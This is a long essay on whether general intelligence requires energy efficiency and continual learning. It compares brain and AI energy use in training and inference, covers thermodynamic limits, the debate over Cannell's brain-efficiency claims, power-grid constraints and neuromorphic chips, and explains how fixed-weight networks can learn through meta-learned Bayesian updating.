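The most direct evidence that forming memories uses energy comes from fruit flies. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained flies and then took away their food and water. Flies that had formed a long-term memory, which requires cells to make new proteins, died about a fifth sooner than flies that had not. Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat (2013), in *To favor survival under food shortage, the brain disables costly memory*, found that well-fed flies formed a long-term memory of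 an odour repeatedly paired with an electric shock, but starved flies did not. When the experimenters activated the neurons that switch on this kind of memory, the starved flies formed the memory and died earlier.

These results come from small brains and one kind of unpleasant memory, so they can't be used to estimate how many watts human learning uses. Lee and Hosangadi treat energy efficiency and continual learning, the two supposed requirements of general intelligence, as complementary. But in the fly they conflict, because learning uses sugar and the fly gives up learning when sugar is short.

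### What AI systems use

An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs large models, draws far more power than a brain. Nvidia rates its H100, the standard chip for large models in 2023 and 2024, at 700 watts, and its Blackwell Ultra of 2025 at up to 1,400. One chip therefore draws as much power as 35 to 70 brains of 20 watts each, before counting memory, networking and cooling. Comparisons with whole machines give larger ratios. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, say that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, from 2023, compares a 12-watt brain with the 21-megawatt supercomputer Frontier, a ratio of 1.75 million. Jamadar and colleagues compare their 17 watts with a 2-megawatt computing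 cluster and call the difference up to six orders of magnitude, though the ratio is about 118,000, or five orders of magnitude.

But these machines do many jobs at once. A 21-megawatt data centre would answer more than 80 million chatbot questions an hour if each one used as much energy as Google reports for its own service.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. Accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours of this. The rest went to ordinary processors and memory, spare machines kept ready for surges in traffic, and cooling and power conversion. Counting only the accelerators while they were working, as many outside estimates do, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The choice between 3 and 20 watts for the brain likewise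 depends on what is counted.

Other figures for short exchanges are close to Google's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain how OpenAI had calculated this. In February 2025, the research group Epoch AI had estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query, but around 40 for one with a very long input of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). That is more than a hundred times as much. The median prompt is short, but people increasingly ask models to do long jobs.

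In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (January 2026), the programmer Simon Couch estimated how much energy such jobs use. He counted the tokens in his own sessions with Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models write and test software by themselves, and multiplied them by estimates of the energy per token. The median session used about 41 watt-hours and a typical working day about 1,300. His result covers one heavy user, and the energy per token is an outsider's guess that could be several times too high or too low. If the estimate is about right, a day of his agents' work used nearly as much energy as three human brains use in 24 hours, or about half as much as one human body.

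Training a model takes far more energy. Meta reported in 2024 that training the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million accelerator-hours at 700 watts per chip, or 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours. An August 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts, and found that this was more than doubling every year. The largest runs of 2026 have therefore probably used more energy than Grok 4's did.

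At the same time, models have come to do more with each watt. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues (2025) used a million real chat and reasoning questions to test more than 20 language models small enough to run on a personal computer. The share of questions a model handled correctly, divided by the power it drew, rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

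The measure has two weaknesses. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so a model that already answers nearly every question correctly can barely improve its score except by drawing less power, even if it can now handle much harder questions. The measure also divides by power rather than energy, so a computer that takes twice as long to answer at the same wattage gets the same score. Still, a fivefold rise in two years is large, and the human brain did not change comparably in that time, so any ratio between brains and models calculated in 2023 is out of date.

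### Twenty years of a person against one training run

A person also needs training. Twenty years contain about 175,000 hours, so a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours by adulthood. Twenty watts is a reasonable figure for children too, although they are smaller. A five-year-old whose body uses 1,000 kilocalories a day at rest runs at 48 watts, and a brain using half of that would run at 24 watts. At 3 watts, the brain's total over 20 years would be about 0.5 megawatt-hours. A whole body at 100 watts uses 17.5 megawatt-hours over the same period.

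Training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, about as much energy as 88,000 people's brains use in their first 20 years at 20 watts each. Counting only 3 watts per person raises the number to 590,000 people, and counting the whole body lowers it to 18,000. There is also a case for counting only the 0.8 watts used to build synapses. That comes to about 0.14 megawatt-hours per person over 20 years, so the training run would equal more than two million people. Training Llama 3.1 took 21.6 gigawatt-hours, or about 6,200 people's brain use over 20 years at 20 watts.

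Whichever of these boundaries we use, training a large model takes thousands of times more energy than educating one person. But many people can use the same trained model. If 100 million people use a model that took 310 gigawatt-hours to train, each user's share is 3.1 kilowatt-hours, about a thousandth of what a brain uses in 20 years. With a billion users, each share would be about 0.3 kilowatt-hours.

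Dividing the 3.5 megawatt-hours used in a doctor's upbringing among 2,000 patients gives 1.75 kilowatt-hours each, which is less than the share of each of the model's 100 million users. A doctor may also practise for 40 years, while developers usually replace a model within a year or two. If the developer trained a replacement every year for 40 years, using the same amount of energy each time, each of the 100 million users would account for 124 kilowatt-hours, or about 70 times as much as each patient. However, the doctor helps only with medicine, while the model also helps with subjects such as tax and Python, so counting the kinds of help each provides could shift the comparison back in the model's favour.

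The figure for the model also leaves out the many experiments and failed runs that come before a final training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. If experiments used four times the energy of the final run, each user's share in the example would rise from 3.1 kilowatt-hours to 15.5. A 20-watt brain would still use over 200 times as much in 20 years.

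So premise 4 of the argument, that large frozen models are not frugal, holds for the energy used to train a single model. Whether it holds for the energy used per person helped depends on the number of users. Dividing the electricity among more users doesn't improve sample efficiency, since a child still becomes fluent with a tiny fraction of the text a model reads.

### One task, done by a person and by a model

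Once both have been trained, the comparison becomes closer and depends even more on where the boundary is drawn. One example is a question that a person could answer in five minutes and a model answers with one ordinary prompt, which uses 0.24 watt-hours by Google's figure. Another is a programming job that would take a person two hours and that an agent finishes in one of Couch's median sessions, which uses 41 watt-hours. Both the two-hour figure and the equal quality of the work are assumptions.

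| What counts as the person | Power | Five-minute question | Person ÷ model | Two-hour job | Person ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort of thinking only | 0.85 W | 0.07 Wh | 0.3 | 1.7 Wh | 0.04 |
| Cortical grey matter (ATP) | 3 W | 0.25 Wh | 1 | 6 Wh | 0.15 |
| Whole brain | 20 W | 1.7 Wh | 7 | 40 Wh | 1 |
| Whole body | 100 W | 8.3 Wh | 35 | 200 Wh | 5 |
| An average American's share of national energy use | about 9,000 W | 750 Wh | 3,100 | 18,000 Wh | 440 |

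A ratio above 1 means the person used more energy than the model. The ratio differs ten-thousandfold between the top and bottom rows, although the person, the model and the task are the same. On the five-minute question, the person uses less energy than the model only if we count just the extra energy used for mental effort, and about the same if we count only cortical grey matter. On the longer job, the whole brain and the agent use about the same amount of energy.

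Which row to use depends on the question. The top row suits someone who is awake anyway and is deciding whether to think about a problem or ask a chatbot. The brain rows suit a designer who wants to know how efficiently biological tissue processes information. Whole-body energy matters for a robot that has to carry its own battery, because an animal's brain also needs a body to supply its energy. The bottom row, which includes heating, transport and everything else, is relevant to a country deciding how many people it can support at a given standard of living, but hardly anyone who compares brains with computers is asking about that.

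The totals in each row could also include the energy used to produce electricity and food. A gas-fired power station burns about two joules of gas to make one joule of electricity. Growing, transporting and cooking food often takes several times the energy the food contains. Including this energy would raise the totals but wouldn't settle whether brains or AI systems use less.

If a user spends one minute reading the model's answer, her body uses about 1.7 watt-hours, seven times what the model used to write it. The model's electricity is therefore a small part of the total energy used in a short exchange, but nearly all of the total when an agent works alone for hours.

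The table leaves out machines that imitate a brain in detail. Chiel and colleagues cite a calculation that copying the brain's known computations would use orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The calculation is based on a project to simulate a mouse brain circuit by circuit. Large language models don't simulate brains this way, so the figure has little to do with how much energy they use.

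### Altman's comparison

Altman discussed these boundaries publicly in February 2026, while visiting India for an AI summit. Asked about AI's energy use, he said it was unfair to compare the energy needed to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. He said training a person takes about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, and before that the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. He preferred to compare the energy a trained model and a trained person each use to answer one question, and thought AI had probably already caught up on that measure.

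He was right to object to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. His claim about single answers also holds for short questions if we count all the energy used by the person's brain or body, but not if we count only the extra energy used to think about the question. It is less clear whether his claim holds for the long tasks that now make up much of heavy users' requests.

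Including evolution does not help Altman's argument. If 100 billion people lived for an average of 30 years at 100 watts, they used about 2.6 trillion megawatt-hours, more than eight million times the energy of Grok 4's training run. But Grok 4, like every large language model, learned from text that some of those people wrote. To be consistent, this energy must be counted for both the person and the model, so it cancels out. That leaves the comparison Altman's remark starts from, between the energy one person uses in 20 years and the energy of one training run. The person uses less by a factor of tens of thousands, unless the run's energy is divided among the model's users.

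Sridhar Vembu, the co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, objected to the comparison itself, saying that he did not want to see a world that equates a piece of technology with a human being. His objection is moral, so energy measurements can't settle it, but it points to a practical difference that affects the calculation. Parents don't raise children to get answers from them, and people don't eat only so that they can work. When a model takes over a job, the person who used to do it still eats and still uses about 100 watts while doing something else. Handing a task to a model therefore saves close to the amount in the top row of the table, which is under a watt, and nearly all of the model's electricity adds to the world's total energy use.

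## Does general intelligence require energy efficiency?

An energy-inefficient machine might fail to reach general intelligence because a law of physics makes it impossible, or because electricity is too expensive or scarce for anyone to run the machine. A physical limit would be the stronger reason because it would hold however cheap or plentiful electricity became.

### The least energy that a computation can use

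Landauer's limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. Under the second law, the total number of possible states cannot decrease, so the cell's surroundings must gain possible states by absorbing heat. Landauer calculated that this takes at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, or 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature (310 kelvin).

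Only operations that lose information have this minimum. The essay *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* illustrates this with addition. If a machine adds two eight-bit numbers, ignores any carry and discards the originals, it reduces 16 bits to 8. Erasing the other 8 bits must release at least 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. If the machine kept one of the originals, it could recover the other by subtraction, so no information would be lost and there would be no minimum under Landauer's argument. This approach, called reversible computing, remains experimental.

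A brain that used all of its 20 watts to erase bits at Landauer's limit could erase about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A 20-megawatt data centre working equally close to the limit could erase a million times as many. Landauer's limit therefore caps how much computing a machine can do per joule, but not how much it can do in total if someone supplies more energy.

### Theorems about intelligence and energy

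Two recent papers try to extend the limit from bits to intelligence or learning. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, gives a system a fixed list of tasks, scores each from 0 for failure to 1 for success, weights the scores by difficulty and adds them up to get the system's intelligence, I. Over τ seconds the system performs N irreversible operations. Each uses at least the Landauer minimum, c, and real hardware wastes energy on top, which he represents by an overhead factor, F. The energy used is then F × N × c. He also assumes that I is never more than α × N, where the constant α stands for the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield. His main theorem follows:

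P / I ≥ cF / (ατ)

where P is the system's power. The ratio of watts to intelligence can never fall below the value on the right.

The argument takes two lines of algebra, and its conclusion depends on the assumption about α. Perrier justifies this assumption by arguing that intelligent agents plan by imagining several futures, choosing one and discarding the rest, and that overwriting the discarded futures in memory is irreversible. This makes it plausible that planning uses some energy, but it doesn't establish that one value of α holds for every possible algorithm. Perrier calls the link between irreversibility and intelligence an assumption and says it is unclear how far it generalises.

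Suppose the theorem is right anyway. Rearranging it gives

I ≤ αPτ / (cF)

which is a ceiling on intelligence, but one that rises in proportion to power. If one machine wastes a hundred times as much energy as another, its F is a hundred times larger, and a hundred times the power restores its ceiling. Task scores also stop at 1. A wasteful machine that did every task perfectly would therefore have the highest possible intelligence by Perrier's measure, and only its watts per unit of intelligence would look bad.

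Perrier's other two theorems also concern ratios. One limits intelligence per watt based on how probable a system's change of state is and how hard it would be to reconstruct the old state from the new one. The other applies the same reasoning to a system that restructures itself and limits how much intelligence it can gain per joule, so it could have been a law about the energy needed for learning. But both printed formulas add a quantity measured per second to a pure number and are missing the Landauer constant, so they can't be used to calculate a figure in watts.

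Perrier also suggests that general and adaptable systems may use more energy than specialised ones, because they do more irreversible processing. If so, a rule that favoured low energy use would favour specialised systems over general ones.

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi measure learning instead of task scores, counting the bits of information about the environment that a learner newly stores in its internal state. For example, a robot that works out which of 1,024 equally likely floor plans matches its building gains ten bits. They show that a learner that gives off Q joules of heat gains at most Q / (kT ln 2) bits, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature.

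The result assumes that the learner and its data never change at the same instant, that the learner exchanges heat with surroundings at a single temperature, and that it reuses a fixed memory, so its own entropy is the same at the end of each round as at the start. The paper also covers the case without the last assumption, where the learner has an unlimited supply of blank memory, all zeros. The learner can flip each blank bit wherever the matching bit of the environment is a 1, which gives it a perfect copy. This step is reversible, so the heat released can be made as small as desired by running the machine slowly enough. But blanking the memory beforehand takes energy, and the limit returns when that energy is counted.

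Real systems are far from this limit. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two versions of the Pythia language model, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which they estimate took 0.8 and 2 megawatt-hours to train. The larger version would encode a billion tokens of text in about 450 million fewer bits, or 0.1 bits fewer for each extra joule of training. That is some 21 orders of magnitude below the limit, though the two figures measure different kinds of bits, and the 0.1 would rise with a longer test text. They attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs to algorithms and engineering losses, not thermodynamics.

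Using more power does make heat harder to remove. An object the size of a brain could not get rid of a megawatt of heat, so a machine that used that much power would have to be spread over a larger space. This need not make it think more slowly than a human. A signal crosses 100 metres of cable in about half a microsecond, while the fastest nerve signals take about a millisecond to travel roughly ten centimetres across a brain. Parts of a warehouse-sized machine could therefore exchange messages about 2,000 times faster than parts of a brain.

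### What evolution selected for

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert argues that the brain's massive energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has highly optimised it for thermodynamic efficiency. This seems reasonable, but the need to find food is enough to explain such efficiency.

Human brains achieve general intelligence on 20 watts, but this is not evidence that a brain using 2,000 watts would fail to. Such a brain would need about 41,000 kilocalories a day, roughly what twenty people eat. An ancestor with one would have starved regardless of its intelligence, so the absence of such brains in animals doesn't show how well they would think.

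When evolution produced general intelligence, it also raised the brain's power consumption. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect from the usual primate body plan, and brain tissue uses around ten times as much power as the same amount of average body tissue. The larger brain presumably helped humans get enough extra food to supply this energy. This history fits the view that intelligence takes more energy at least as well as the view that it takes less.

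### Is the brain near a physical limit?

Jacob Cannell makes the most ambitious claim about the brain's efficiency, arguing in his online analysis *Brain Efficiency* that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy a conventional computer of its size would need for the same work.

Much of the case rests on the energy needed for wiring. The brain has about a billion metres of nerve fibre, each part of which carries perhaps ten bits a second. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which needs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules to pass on a bit reliably. On this model, the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt. The synapses perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second, each roughly equivalent to a multiplication. He estimates that an analogue device needs at least 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt. The whole brain uses only about ten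 times the combined total. He concludes that computers will become more like brains as engineers approach the same limits.

Critics objected to almost every step. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* accepts that storing a bit reliably takes more energy than the Landauer minimum, but points out that a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analogue, and the essay puts the minimum energy for a digital eight-bit multiplication at under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

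Cannell replied that recovering energy in this way belongs to reversible computing, and that he had meant only the kind of computer people know how to build. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". Wolpert reports that statistical physicists regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter, which supports Cannell on the practical question.

Cannell's model of wires held up less well. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest, funded by Cannell and two others, for technical arguments about his claims. One winner considered 100 metres of coaxial cable. A 1-watt signal loses about 0.9 watts as heat along the cable, which can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's model puts the minimum at 10 or more. Another winner,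 the physicist Steven Byrnes, argued that the ordinary equations for electrical wires are inconsistent with the model's tiles. The organiser, who had previously given a talk on Cannell's perspective, became much more sceptical of it, though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

Another physicist, Jess Riedel, thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), he gave the example of biological systems that use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

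The critics have the stronger argument about thermodynamics, though Cannell may still be right that engineers would struggle to beat the brain's efficiency by much with conventional parts. Either way, the dispute is about how little energy a machine with the brain's abilities could use. Even if Cannell were right about everything, a machine that used a hundred times as much energy as the brain could have the same abilities.

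### What a wasteful AGI would cost to run

Cannell himself expected the first AGI to be inefficient. He estimated that a neural network the size of a brain would fill the memory of about 1,000 graphics processors. Those processors could then run about 1,000 copies at once on a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per copy, which is fifty times the brain's 20 watts. He estimated that electricity and cooling for each copy would cost about $2,000 a year, and renting professional-grade processors perhaps $20,000.

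One reader replied that energy efficiency was irrelevant to predicting the future of AGI. Cannell answered that any design using a billion times the brain's energy would probably cost too much to train. The reader agreed but still thought energy efficiency was irrelevant, because a design that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would also be impractical, yet nobody plans research around avoiding it. The reader thought that electricity made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing, and both agreed that needing a thousand times the brain's energy would not stop anyone.

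A machine that used a billion times as much power as the brain's 20 watts would draw 20 gigawatts. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so one such machine would take up two-thirds of it. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost about $2 an hour in electricity. So energy use has a practical limit, but that limit is well above the brain's 20 watts.

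Where an AGI would fall depends on how much computing it needs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) estimates 10¹⁴ operations a second, which he regards as a very conservative upper limit. He bases this on the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 pulses a second, and counts one arithmetic operation per pulse.

He considers the limit conservative because copying the brain's mechanism is a wasteful way to get the same results. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would need vastly more to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. In 2011 even the fastest computers were too slow to run the 1972 game Pong by simulating each of its components.

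An Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card can do 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, so Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with this card could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. Nvidia rates the card at 450 watts.

His estimate applies to a program that researchers have had several years to refine after discovering how to build it, and he expects that such an AGI will need important new ideas. Of the ways he could be wrong, he thinks the most likely is that researchers miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. He first thought that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of information, then raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. That would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but he still stood by his main estimate.

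The median forecast on Metaculus in early 2023 was much higher: an AGI with human abilities would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second five years after the first AGI. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts Nvidia's H100 chip at up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second per watt. At that efficiency, Byrnes's figure requires about 70 watts and the Metaculus figure about 210 kilowatts. Electricity for the chips alone would cost less than a cent an hour in the first case and about $21 an hour in the second, which is comparable to many people's wages.

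At the forecasters' figure, then, energy would make the machine too expensive for clerical work in many countries but still cheap for research. High energy use would limit how many copies could run and what they could be used for, but it would not make any copy less intelligent.

### Electricity supply in 2025 and 2026

Developers have run into power shortages. In an interview in autumn 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. The grid often causes the delay because a new data centre needs transmission lines and generating capacity that take years to build. Elon Musk's company xAI avoided part of this delay in Memphis by running gas turbines next to its data centre.

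PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, holds auctions in which generators commit to being available in a future year. Prices in these auctions also rose, from $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in mid-2024 to $329 for the year starting in mid-2026, and PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase.

Local opposition also blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of American data centre projects in about three months of 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that they sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

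None of this had stopped growth by late 2026. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and in December 2025 its researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. However, most of the capacity planned for large projects was not yet running. OpenAI's Stargate project, which aims for more than 9 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026.

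Efficiency matters a great deal to these companies because it lets them train larger models on the electricity they can get. The power used to train the largest models has doubled each year while the hardware has become about 40% more efficient, so the computation used has grown about 2.8-fold a year. After five years of that growth, training would take more than five times as much power if the hardware had not become more efficient.

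If AGI requires a training run far larger than any so far, inefficiency could delay it by years, and perhaps prevent it in a country whose voters refuse new data centres. This is the strongest version of the claim that energy efficiency is necessary. But it depends on where and when a developer builds, and a developer could overcome a power shortage with either more power stations or better chips.

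### Robots and phones

A machine that has to carry its own energy faces a tighter limit. The robotics company Figure says its third humanoid robot has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery and runs for about five hours, which implies an average draw of 460 watts. The table adds the power draw of different computers to those 460 watts. The running times it lists are slightly too short, because the 460 watts already include the robot's own computer.

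| Computer added to the robot | Extra power | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| As economical as a brain | 20 W | 4.8 hours |
| Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a module for robots, at its maximum | 130 W | 3.9 hours |
| One RTX 4090 | 450 W | 2.5 hours |
| Cannell's estimate for one brain-scale agent | 1,000 W | 1.6 hours |

Replacing the Jetson Thor with a computer that used as little power as a brain would add less than an hour of running time, because the motors and other parts use most of the energy. Even a robot whose onboard computer used Cannell's kilowatt could work for an hour and a half and then swap batteries.

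A robot can also do most of its computation in a data centre over a wireless connection, keeping only its fast reactions on board. That would suit a warehouse but not a mine or the seabed, where a robot may lose contact. Energy efficiency is close to a practical necessity for robots that work alone in such places, but working there is an extra requirement that most definitions of AGI do not include.

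Running an AGI on a phone would be harder still. A typical phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so even an AGI as efficient as the brain, which uses about 20 watts, would drain it in about 45 minutes.

### Neuromorphic chips

Ordinary processors store a model's weights in memory and move them to the arithmetic units for each use. Moving them often takes more energy than the arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from neurons, keep memory beside the arithmetic units, and many compute only when a signal arrives, as neurons do. Toyoizumi and colleagues group such lessons from biology under architecture, signalling and learning algorithms.

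*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu et al., 2025) describes a very small language model, with 370 million parameters, adapted to run on Intel's neuromorphic research chip. In preliminary results, the model produced text up to three times as fast as a conventional language model on a small graphics processor and used half the energy, which is a modest gain.

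IBM reported a larger gain in energy efficiency in 2024 for NorthPole, a brain-inspired chip that stores all of a model's weights in on-chip memory. Sixteen NorthPole processors ran a model with 3 billion parameters at 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or about 0.024 joules per token. IBM compared this with several graphics processors set to respond as fast as possible, and found NorthPole about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest of them. Operators usually run graphics processors more slowly but more efficiently by handling many requests together, so NorthPole's advantage would be smaller in ordinary use.

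NorthPole also shows that an efficient machine can use a lot of power. If the hardware scaled in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need more than 5,000 of these processors and over 200 kilowatts. That system could serve an enormous number of users with very little energy per token, but it could not run a single agent on 20 watts.

### Could a trillion parameters run on 20 watts?

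Sutton and Javed have set Oak Lab a target of 20 watts for a trillion parameters. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton justified the target by arguing that if computing per watt doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so engineers will be able to do with 20 watts what now takes 2,000.

Computers did improve that quickly for a long time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite a doubling of efficiency every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2009. But Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips improved by 40% a year, which means a doubling about every two years. At that rate, efficiency would increase 29-fold in ten years, and 2,000 watts would fall to about 69. Reaching 20 watts would take nearly 14 years.

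The starting point is also doubtful. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte each. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would need four chips, which together can draw up to 5,600 watts. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would fall to about 190 watts in ten years. A single agent might not keep all four chips busy. Javed also thinks that the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but nobody has yet demonstrated this.

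Better software could make up the difference. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a 5.3-fold gain per watt over two years. Measured per joule, the gain was 18-fold, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware 5.9. If software alone brought another factor of 3.1 over the next ten years, Sutton's 69 watts would become 22. That is slower than the recent pace, but the recent gains came from small models answering single questions and may not carry over to an agent that learns as it works.

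The most promising way to save energy may be to leave most of the parameters unused at any moment. Byrnes thinks the brain works this way, because people often miss a connection until someone reminds them, which would not happen if the brain checked everything it knew several times a second. An agent that used only a small part of its trillion parameters for each decision could keep the rest in slower memory that draws less power. It would need a good way to find the right part, and to change that part without damaging the others when it learns.

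## Can a system learn while its weights stay fixed?

An agent that learns by changing its weights risks damaging abilities it already has. Keeping the weights fixed avoids that risk. Some very simple systems do learn with fixed weights, although Sutton and others doubt that a system can really learn that way.

### A fixed rule for two slot machines

Suppose a player faces two slot machines and doesn't know how often either one pays. She counts the wins and the pulls for each machine, and estimates its chance of paying as

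(wins + 1) / (pulls + 2)

An untried machine starts at 1/2, and a machine that has paid 7 times in 10 pulls gets 8/12, or about 67%. Adding 1 to the wins and 2 to the pulls stops her from jumping to conclusions, since one win in one pull gives 2/3 rather than certainty. If every chance of paying from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset, the formula gives exactly the average of all the possible chances, each weighted by how well it fits the results so far. This weighting is Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in.

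Suppose one machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 40%. At first she can only guess, so she wins 55% of her pulls. Later her counts usually point to the better machine, and she wins close to 70%. She chose her rule before she started and never changed it, so only the four counts on her notepad changed.

Playing well takes slightly more than the formula. If the first machine pays on its first pull, its estimate is 2/3 and the other's is 1/2. A player who always picks the higher estimate may then never try the other machine, even if it pays 90% of the time. A better rule gives each machine a score called a Gittins index and picks the machine with the highest score. The score is higher than the estimated chance, especially for machines the player has hardly tried. The score depends only on the counts, so this rule is fixed too.

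A fixed rule can learn, but only the kinds of thing that its design allows for. The formula treats each machine's chance of paying as constant, so it adjusts slowly when that chance changes. If a machine pays 700 times in 1,000 pulls and then drops to 10%, she needs about 500 more pulls before her estimate falls to 1/2. A rule that counted only the latest 50 pulls would be just as fixed but would need only about 17. Neither rule could learn that a machine pays on exactly every second pull. The estimate would stay near 1/2 forever, though a child would spot the pattern.

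### Networks that learn through their state

A neural network can do what the player does. Recurrent networks have an internal state as well as weights, which is a set of numbers that the network updates at every step and carries forward to the next. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe such a network with two equations:

y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t−1})

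s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t−1})

Here x_t is the latest input (for example, which machine the agent pulled and whether it paid), y_t is the output, s_t is the state, and w stands for the weights, which are the same at every step. For the player, s is the four counts, g adds one to the relevant counts, and f picks a machine.

Developers don't have to write f and g by hand. They can use meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. The trainer draws a new pair of slot machines, resets the state, lets the network play 20 pulls, shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have won more, and then repeats the process with many other pairs. The better machine differs from pair to pair, so the weights can raise the score only by storing a method for finding it, not its identity. The state stores what the network has learned about the current pair.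 Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, make the same contrast with mazes. An agent that trains in one maze learns the way through it, but an agent that trains in many learns how to explore a new one.

They also explain why the resulting method approximates Bayesian updating. For example, a network might be trained to predict whether a machine's next pull will pay, with each machine's chance of paying drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some machines that pay 7 times in their first 10 pulls have a high chance of paying and were unlucky, while others have a low chance and were lucky. Across all training runs with this history, the eleventh pull pays in 8/12, or 2/3, of cases. Training therefore pushes the network's output after such a history towards 2/3, because that answer gives the lowest average error. The network ends up with the player's estimate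 without being given the formula.

In general, let P(θ) be the probability that the trainer picks task θ, and P(τ | θ) the probability that this task produces the sequence τ. Training minimises the average of −log π(τ), where π(τ) is the probability that the network gives to the sequence. The minimum is at

π*(τ) = Σ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

summed over all tasks. Splitting this into one prediction at a time gives

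π*(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

which is the Bayesian prediction. Each task makes a forecast, and the forecast counts for more if the past makes that task more probable. (AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, weighs environments in the same way.) The derivation assumes that training gets close to the minimum, and that the real task is one of those the trainer could have drawn. A machine that pays on every second pull is outside that set, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

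Mikulik and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like this. They trained small recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, all simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behaviour. In one of the slot-machine tasks, every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely, as in the player's formula. With their weights fixed, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from ideal players that used Gittins indices. In the examples shown, the networks kept this up for 30 steps, although they had been trained on only 20.

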